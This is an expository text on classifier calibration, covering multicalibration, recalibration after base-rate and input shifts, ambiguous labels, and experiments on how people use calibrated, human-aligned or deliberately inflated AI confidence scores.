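Ordinary recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, which is part of the refinement error, but recalibrating each region separately can. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that this keeps the predictions calibrated and never raises the grouping loss. The reduction equals the variance of the new predicted values among cases that previously had the same predicted value. Recalibrating smokers and non-smokers separately would reduce the grouping loss here by 0.04, leaving 0.006.

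### Calibration within every group on a list

Recalibrating by region works if the regions don't overlap, but patients belong to many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list, however much the groups overlap. The definition allows a small gap of up to α between stated and real risk, and exempts up to a share α of each group.

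Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted predictions to be fair. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, the community's average. The predictions would be calibrated for the community, but the lender would turn away its creditworthy members. Calibration within every possible group would require perfect predictions, so the researchers ask for it only in groups that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as any combination of four attributes.

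The algorithm repeats one kind of correction:

1. Start with a probability of 0.5 for everyone, or with an existing model's predictions.
2. Pick a group and a narrow range of stated probabilities, and take the group's members whose current prediction is in that range. Skip the set if it is too small.
3. Compare their average prediction with the observed frequency. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all their predictions by the gap.
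4. Continue until no group and range has a gap that is too large.

Take the 400 patients, with three groups on the list: everyone, smokers and people over 60.

| Correction | Observed frequency | Smokers over 60 | Younger smokers | Non-smokers over 60 | Younger non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Smokers at 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Over-60s at 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
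| Over-60s at 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Smokers at 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Everyone at 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Correcting the over-60s opened a new gap among the smokers, which is why the algorithm has to keep going back. It must stop eventually, because every correction lowers the Brier score by the squared gap times the share of patients it affects. The five reductions here add up to 0.046, the whole grouping loss. (The algorithm doesn't always get that far, since risks can vary in ways that no group on the list captures.)

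The same argument explains why multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any collection of models, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error at most 6α above that of the best model in the collection. They also prove that if the corrections change a model a lot, they improve it.

Multicalibration needs more data than plain calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Plain calibration takes 1/ε². Halving the error therefore requires eight times as many cases, compared with four times for plain calibration and 128 times for the original multicalibration algorithm, measured the same way. The methods that achieve 1/ε³ choose their predictions partly at random, so two identical patients can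 get different risk estimates.

With a fixed list of groups, 1/ε² is enough, because the model can report the observed frequency in each combination of groups. But ten groups can form 1,024 combinations, and each needs enough cases. These results also weight each group's error by its size, so a group with 1% of patients could have an ECE of 0.5 and contribute only 0.005.

Multicalibration gives a stronger guarantee about decisions than plain calibration does. Plain calibration ensures that trusting the stated risks is the best way to use them, but another model may still be better. In the example, the rule "treat smokers" beats a calibrated model that gives everyone 30%. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proves a stronger result for predictions that are multicalibrated with respect to a class of models. Users can convert these predictions into actions by a simple rule based on their own losses, and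 do nearly as well as with the best model in the class for those losses. The developer doesn't need to know the losses in advance, but the proof assumes that they are convex and change gradually with the action.

According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), a later theorem drops the convexity assumption and requires less than multicalibration. Overall calibration is enough if the predictions are also multiaccurate, meaning that the average prediction in each group matches the average outcome. Multiaccuracy is easier to check because it needs only one average per group, while calibration needs many cases at each stated probability, as *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out.

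More labelled data can solve the problem of groups only if the records contain the attributes that define those groups. If nobody recorded which patients smoke, the hospital has to start collecting that information. The groups needn't be demographic, and could even be defined by how confident the user is.

### When the base rate changes

Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 2.4% of patients develop a complication, and a second hospital, where 9.7% do, adopts it. Bayes' rule gives the correction. For any patient,

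odds of the complication = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the patient's symptoms and test results are among people who develop the complication than among those who don't. If it is the same at both hospitals, only the base-rate odds change, from 0.0246 to 0.107, and every patient's odds are 4.37 times as high. For a patient with a stated risk of 5%, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.23, so the true risk is 19%. A doctor who treats patients only when their stated risk is at least 10% would wrongly leave this patient untreated.

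Multiplying the odds by 4.37 is an intercept-only update, because it adds 1.47 to every patient's log-odds and leaves the calibration slope unchanged. The second hospital needs to know only its own base rate to make this update.

The two rates come from *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) predict serious coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. They developed the model at a hospital in Suzhou, where 55 of 2,334 children had such aneurysms, and tested it at one in Fuzhou, where 43 of 443 did. The model greatly overestimated the risk in Fuzhou, with an average prediction of about 46%, although from the incidence alone we would expect a model calibrated in Suzhou to underestimate it.

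The miscalibration came from the training data. Because aneurysms are rare, the team had oversampled them until they made up 49% of the training cases, so the model learned a base rate far above that of either hospital. Its predictions were about 18 times too high in Suzhou and five times too high in Fuzhou. The error was smaller in Fuzhou because the incidence there was higher, although the paper's discussion attributes the miscalibration to the difference in incidence between the hospitals.

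An intercept-only update corrected the average in Fuzhou. Moving from a base rate of 49% to one of 9.7% should take an intercept change of about −2.2, which turns a predicted 50% into 10%. But the slope stayed at about 0.7, and predictions above 20% were still too high. The Brier score fell from 0.241 to 0.089, but a constant forecast of 9.7% would score 0.088. The updated model beat treating everybody and treating nobody at thresholds from 7% to 22%, though the team appears to have fitted and tested the update on the same children.

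Calibration can also deteriorate within a single hospital as its patients, tests and treatments change, a problem medical researchers call calibration drift. The simplest way to monitor it is to compare the number of events in each period with the sum of the predicted risks. Zhang and colleagues mention drift but had no follow-up data to look for it. Their figures suggest that a hospital would notice only a large drift for an outcome this rare. Fuzhou's 43 cases took 12 years to accumulate, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected events after the update still ran from 0.66 to 1.53.

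### When the inputs get worse

An intercept-only update is not enough if the evidence changes, for example because a camera is out of focus. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested networks on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over these 80 conditions.

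| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped, but ECE still rose steeply as the distortion got stronger. The temperature was fitted on clean images, and on distorted ones accuracy falls faster than confidence. Ensembles stayed better calibrated, and five networks gave most of the gain.

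Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in three recent designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT), which are underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy in these networks too, but because they start out underconfident, their ECE fell as distortion increased.

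This makes recalibration risky, because it removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the distortion. At the two highest intensities, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. A team that expects distorted images might therefore do better not to recalibrate such a network, although its calibration on undistorted images would then remain poor.

Newer models can also lose calibration when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models, about half of them trained on satellite or aerial images, by adding a simple classifier on top of each. On two datasets of colour images, the satellite models' average ECE rose from 0.023 on clean images to 0.44 under simulated cloud of medium severity. The general-purpose models' average rose from 0.024 to 0.25. These classifiers started out well calibrated, so they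 had no underconfidence to offset a shift towards overconfidence. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not prevent the decline. A third method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Referring doubtful cases doesn't help here either. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models' confidence stayed so high that a rule based on it would have referred almost no cases.

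Labelled images from the new conditions would solve this problem, but more clean images would not. If nobody can get those labelled images in time, the user needs another measurement, such as an estimate of cloud cover or the output of a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, to show when to stop trusting the confidence values.

### When experts disagree about the label

So far every case has had one correct label. Now suppose seven of every ten dermatologists would call a certain kind of skin lesion melanoma. Most datasets keep only the majority vote, so "melanoma" counts as right for every lesion of this kind. A classifier that predicts melanoma with a confidence of 0.7 then looks underconfident, and recalibration pushes its confidence towards 1. But a patient who asked another dermatologist would hear "melanoma" only 70% of the time.

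*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on artificial data with three clusters of points. The labels in two clusters are certain, while annotators split 70 to 30 over the third. Temperature scaling on majority votes lowered the ECE measured against those votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the ECE measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' opinions rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. A developer who had kept only the majority votes would have seen the improvement and missed the increase.

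They then used two datasets with many human labels per item. One has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The other, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, where people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They fitted the recalibration on half of each dataset and measured the ECE against individual opinions on the other half:

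| Recalibration | Photographs (ResNet-50) | Sentence pairs (RoBERTa-Large) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Temperature scaling on majority votes | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Dirichlet calibration on majority votes | 4.46% | 11.55% |
| Temperature scaling on all opinions | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| Temperature scaling on one random opinion per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |

A more flexible method did not help when it was fitted to the votes. Fitting to the opinions removed most of the error and, for the photographs, raised the fitted temperature from 2.03 to 3.18.

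One opinion per item worked as well as a hundred because single opinions, taken across many items, still reflect how often people disagree. If 70% of experts would call a lesion melanoma, then about 700 of 1,000 such lesions get that label from a single randomly chosen expert, and log loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.7. Collecting one opinion per item may therefore cost less than the usual practice of collecting several labels and voting. For datasets that keep only the result of the vote, Tao and colleagues offer a method that softens the labels using the classifier's average confidence. It lowered the ECE to 1.57% and 4.16%, although it uses no information about where people disagree. They also report gains on two sets of skin images, but this evidence is weaker because they simulated the dermatologists' opinions.

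Disputed labels thus call for a different target more than for more data, but the spread of opinion isn't always the right target. Tao and colleagues treat disagreement as irreducible uncertainty about the task. That seems right for an ambiguous sentence, where no further fact would settle the matter. But the animal in a blurry photograph really was a cat or a dog, and a biopsy can usually settle whether a lesion is melanoma. If the user wants to know the chance of cancer, the classifier needs calibrating against biopsies rather than the majority vote or the full range of opinions, because ten dermatologists can agree and all be wrong.

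## What people do with calibrated confidence

The argument for calibration assumes a user who compares the stated probability with a threshold and acts on the result. Few people use classifiers like that. Users often have an opinion before they see the classifier's output, they ignore some of its advice and follow the rest, and hardly any of them work out a threshold. Only experiments can show whether calibrated confidence improves their decisions, and the results so far are only mildly encouraging.

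### Showing people the confidence

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions, gaining 5 cents for a correct final answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one. After making a first guess, they could keep it or switch to the model's prediction. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated and shown in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

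Participants who couldn't see the model's confidence relied on the model about equally often at every confidence level. Those who could see it relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%. So they understood the numbers and adjusted their trust sensibly, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75% of the time, and the model was more accurate at all five confidence levels. Always following the model would therefore work better on average than using its confidence to decide when to overrule it. Half of the participants knew the person's marital status, an important fact that their model lacked, but this made no significant difference. The experiment shows that people can read a calibrated number, but in this task reading it could do little to improve their decisions. With only nine people in each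 of its eight versions, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Without help, people solved 24.6% of them. With an AI's answer, they solved 53.5% to 60.5%, depending on what else was on the screen. They did best when the screen also showed the AI's probability for each option, but the differences between the four kinds of help could be due to chance. On logic questions from a law school admission test, 80 other people did no better with probabilities (47.0%) than with the answer alone (48.5%). Explanations written by a language model raised their accuracy to 72.5%.

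People failed to use some of the information in the probabilities for the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a fixed rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. But we learn little from this about calibrated confidence in particular, because they chose the questions so that the AI was wrong on exactly four in ten, which probably spoiled any calibration its probabilities had.

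### Calibrated against uncalibrated numbers

To test the effect of calibration, researchers have to show calibrated confidence to some people and uncalibrated confidence to others, rather than compare showing confidence with showing none. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison on two tasks. In one, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Isotonic regression had reduced the ECE of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008 and that of the loan predictions from 0.064 to 0.006.

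People trusted the calibrated predictions no more than the uncalibrated ones. Calibration also barely changed the correlation between predictions and ratings, raising it slightly for rain and lowering it slightly for loans.

Nizri and colleagues conclude that calibration is not enough by itself, but the correlation between people's ratings and the forecasts is a poor test of its value. Suppose a system shows 90% on days when it really rains 70% of the time. People who believe it will cancel picnics as readily as they would for a true 90%, so their ratings will correlate just as strongly with the forecasts, but they will cancel too many picnics. If people respond the same way to calibrated and miscalibrated numbers, errors in the numbers will cause errors in their decisions, which is a reason to calibrate.

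The study also tested a correction based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risks. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value fitted to Americans in an earlier survey, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. So for a prediction to feel like 79%, the system should show 90%. Applying this correction to the calibrated predictions raised the correlation significantly in both tasks. Some of the increase may arise only because the correction spreads out the displayed numbers, and a wider spread tends to raise a correlation. The study measured how closely people followed the predictions, not whether they made better decisions.

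### Advice made overconfident on purpose

A more direct challenge to calibration comes from Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They used four tasks with two possible answers each: dating a painting, recognising an American city from a photograph, detecting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing income from census data. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was right about 80% of the time, which participants knew, and it was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. (It was really the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for a model.)

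In about half of all cases, people did not move their marker at all. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much. They then used these simulated users to find the most helpful distortion of the form

displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

where both log-odds refer to the recommended answer. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.92, and one barely above 0.5 becomes 0.73. The fitted distortion made the advice much more confident, especially when it had been close to 50%.

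Fifty new American participants per task received either the original or the distorted advice, assigned at random. Final accuracy improved more with the distorted advice in nearly all the tasks. Among 100 British participants, final accuracy with the distorted advice was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. With both countries combined, the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

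The likely reason is that people made too little use of good advice. In the original data on paintings, people were right 63.7% of the time before seeing the advice and 75.5% afterwards, while the advice was right 90.1% of the time. The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people generally discount advice from others because they can't see the reasoning behind it, and that they do the same with advice from AI. If the advice is that much better than the person's own judgment, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their accuracy, including exaggerated confidence.

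By the same explanation, inflated confidence would do harm if the person were a better judge than the advice. In all four tasks, the advice was more accurate than the average participant. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, people who rely on advice too much should get underconfident advice. The participants weren't experts and never learned whether individual answers were right, so they had no chance to discover that the confidence was inflated.

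### When the person knows something the classifier doesn't

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offer a different explanation for why calibrated confidence helps people less than expected. The guarantee for calibrated predictions does not extend to decisions in which a doctor combines the classifier's confidence with their own judgement of the patient.

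An example with four equally common kinds of patient shows what can go wrong. The table gives the doctor's and the classifier's confidence that the patient has the disease. The doctor forms theirs before seeing the classifier's.

| Doctor's confidence | Classifier's confidence | True probability | Best answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 60% |
| Low | 0.6 | 0.3 | No | 70% |
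| High | 0.4 | 0.2 | No | 80% |
| High | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes | 90% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated. Of the patients it gives 0.4, 40% have the disease (the average of 0.6 and 0.2), and of those it gives 0.6, 60% have it. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 55% of patients have the disease when that confidence is high and 45% when it is low. The best rule is right 75% of the time.

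No doctor is likely to find that rule. It says yes to a patient when both confidences are low, and changes to no if either one rises. A sensible doctor who says yes at one pair of confidences would also say yes if either confidence were higher. Only six rules for these patients have this property:

| Patients who get a "yes" | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Only those with high and 0.6 | 70% |
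| All with high | 55% |
| All with 0.6 | 60% |
| All except those with low and 0.4 | 45% |
| All | 50% |

So a doctor who trusts higher confidence more is right at most 70% of the time. That is still better than the classifier alone (60%) or the doctor alone (55%). The calibrated numbers are therefore useful here, but they don't let the doctor use all the information in the two sources.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many situations have this structure. A better classifier does not necessarily help, because even if its output is the exact probability of the disease given all its inputs, the doctor's confidence can depend on further information in a way that makes every sensible rule fall short. The theorem does not show how common such situations are.

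### Human alignment

The example goes wrong because the disease becomes less common as one of the confidences rises. Human alignment is the property that this never happens. If h stands for the person's confidence and b for the classifier's, it requires

P(event | h, b) ≤ P(event | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

In the example, the worst violation is between patients rated low and 0.4, of whom 60% have the disease, and patients rated high and 0.4, of whom 20% do. The difference between these two rates, 0.4, is the maximum alignment error.

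Real classifiers will be only approximately aligned. A classifier is α-aligned if no violation exceeds α, after setting aside at most a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that some sensible rule then comes close to the best possible one. If the payoff is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the shortfall is at most 2.5α, so an α of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points. With perfect alignment, a sensible rule can be optimal. Like the guarantee for calibration, this result shows that a good rule exists, but people still have to find it.

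A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, with cases grouped by the person's own confidence. Suppose every stated probability in each group is within α/2 of the true frequency. If one case has a higher stated probability than another, its true frequency can then be lower by at most α, because the two errors add up to at most α. This holds even if the two cases are in different groups, so the classifier is α-aligned. It is also calibrated overall, because it is calibrated in every group.

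The groups don't overlap, so the developer can simply recalibrate the classifier separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the four stated probabilities become 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. A doctor who says yes when the probability is above 0.5 is now right 75% of the time.

This solution changes the doctor's role, because the doctor has to report "low" or "high" confidence before the system can compute its own. The number the system then shows already includes all the information in that report, so a doctor who adjusts it for the same hunch would count the hunch twice.

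### Does alignment help in practice?

For a first test, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used public data on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues had studied, with 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans. People raised their confidence more when the classifier's confidence was higher, whatever their own had been, which supports the assumption that they follow sensible rules. Alignment differed a lot between tasks and was best for recognising cities and worst for guessing incomes. Measured by the AUROC, people with advice did better than the classifier alone only on the cities task.

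This fits the theory only loosely. The average alignment error was 20 times as large for incomes as for paintings, yet people with advice nearly matched the classifier on incomes (an AUROC of 79.9% against 80.0%) and were well behind it on paintings (82.0% against 86.7%). Alignment therefore doesn't predict the size of the gap, and the four tasks differ in many other ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that they compared different tasks and did not show that better alignment improves decisions on any one task. They ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution until someone has tested that in an experiment.

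In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black, and stated their confidence that it would be red. They then saw a classifier's confidence that it would be red and could change their guess.

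The classifier was calibrated by design. For each of its 12 confidence values there were two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than that value implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The experimenters controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. They showed one group of about 100 people too few red cards from the redder pile of each pair and too many from the other. As a result, when a person had low confidence in red, the pile often had more red cards than the classifier's confidence implied. A second group saw a fair sample of cards, and a third saw cards biased in the opposite direction.

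The fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the first group's, but with the classifier's confidence recalibrated separately for each level of the participant's own confidence. The recalibration used data from 302 additional people.

| Cards on display | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the classifier's confidence | 0.10 | 0.090 |
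| Biased towards the classifier's confidence | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| The same, with recalibration | 0.12 | 0.033 |

When their first guess was the wrong colour for the pile, participants in the two better aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the right one than those in the worst aligned group. The worst aligned group had a lower measured ECE than either of the other two, so the usual measure of calibration would not have predicted its worse result.

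Part of this large difference may come from the cards. Biasing them towards the classifier's confidence makes the classifier agree more often with a participant's wrong guess, which it then can't correct. Better alignment also had a drawback, because in some rounds the classifier's confidence led participants in those groups to abandon a correct first guess.

The fairest comparison is between the two groups that saw the same kind of cards. Recalibration nearly halved the maximum alignment error, but people's final guesses matched the better colour only about two percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect larger gains from finer bins and more data, which is plausible but untested. The theorem also cannot explain the larger differences between groups, because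 the best sensible rule would have been almost equally accurate in every group.

One candidate is how hard the rule is to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a decision maker who starts with no knowledge of the best rule and sees the true outcome after every decision. With alignment, the decision maker only has to learn one cutoff on the classifier's confidence for each level of their own, rather than the right action for every pair of their confidence and the classifier's. The total loss from learning over T decisions then grows roughly as √(H × T) instead of √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of confidence levels that the person and the classifier use. If the classifier uses 100 levels, alignment reduces the loss about tenfold, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

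They checked this on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Learning methods that looked for cutoffs lost less than one that treated every pair separately, except on the income task, which was the worst aligned. The learners were algorithms, so whether people also learn faster from an aligned classifier remains to be tested.

### Confidence that drifts

Human alignment relates the classifier's confidence to the person's, which it treats as fixed. But the person's confidence changed in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where 270 people made 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, then another 40 alone. During the second stage, people's confidence in their own answers drifted towards the AI's, and some of the drift persisted in the third stage. The drift was smaller when people learned after each answer whether it was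 right.

Suppose that, in the example with four kinds of patient, the doctor's confidence drifts until it is low whenever the classifier gives 0.4 and high whenever it gives 0.6. The doctor's confidence then adds nothing to the classifier's, and even the best rule is right only 60% of the time, down from 75%. Drift would also undermine a system recalibrated for each level of the doctor's confidence, because "high" would no longer mean what it meant when the developer collected the data. Such a system would need new data from people who have been using it for a while.

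People's trust in a classifier also changes, even when the classifier doesn't, and this affects whether they accept its advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 patients with help from a simulated assistant whose confidence was perfectly calibrated. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the assistant. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

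### Change the number, or help people use it?

These experiments suggest that calibration alone won't make people decide well. Developers could either adjust the confidence scores further or leave them calibrated and help people use them.

Multicalibration achieves both human alignment and calibration, but it loses some of the simplicity of a calibrated number. Two doctors with different hunches would see different probabilities for the same scan. Each probability would be right for its group of cases, but neither could go into the patient's file as "the classifier's estimate" without a note of which doctor had been asked. Before adopting multicalibration, a hospital could check whether its classifier is poorly aligned. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest recording doctors' confidence alongside the outcomes and using these records to measure how well different models are aligned.

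Deliberately overconfident advice gives up calibration, and with it the protection for users whose costs the developer doesn't know. For example, the distortion with α = 1 and β = 1 displays at least 0.73 for any recommendation, so someone who accepts labels above 0.7 would accept every one, including those only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The correction from prospect theory may help people who judge a number by feel, but it similarly misleads anyone who uses the displayed 90% to calculate costs.

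Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their altered advice can mislead users and say that their method is not ready for practical use. They defend it as a nudge for people who don't grasp what a confidence of 0.7 means. This defence seems weak in a hospital or a court, where decision-makers are accountable and may have to explain what they relied on. The benefit also might not last. Once people discover that the numbers are inflated, they have good reason to discount them, and they may keep doing so after the inflation stops.

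Steering people's confidence in themselves raises the same concern more sharply. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) had 121 people predict stock movements from short company reports. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its prediction 42% of the time if their own confidence was low and 23% of the time if it was high. From differences like this, the researchers estimate that controlling people's confidence could improve the human-AI team's performance by nearly 50%. But they did not control anyone's confidence. The estimate comes from comparing decisions that people happened to make with high or low confidence, and it measures changes in how often they accepted advice rather than changes in accuracy. The researchers propose controlling confidence by changing the emotional tone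 of a text while keeping its facts, which readers could hardly notice or correct for.

Presentation and training avoid the problem of honesty, and some evidence for them is encouraging. Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons in favour of the assistant's answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. This reduced misplaced reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%, with no change to the stated confidence. The method relied on participants reporting their trust after every case, which busy doctors may not do, and attempts to infer trust from behaviour were not accurate enough. Immediate feedback reduced the drift in Li and colleagues' experiment, but it is harder to give in a clinic than in a game because the outcome may take years to appear.

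A simpler remedy would be to tell people how their own record compares with the classifier's. The participants who dated paintings knew that the advice was about 80% accurate, but they could not know that they themselves were right only 64% of the time. If the problem is that people underrate good advice, this comparison addresses it directly, using only true numbers. But it may not be enough. When Takayanagi and colleagues told people that the AI was 80% accurate instead of 51%, the share who switched to its prediction after disagreeing rose only from 27% to 36%.
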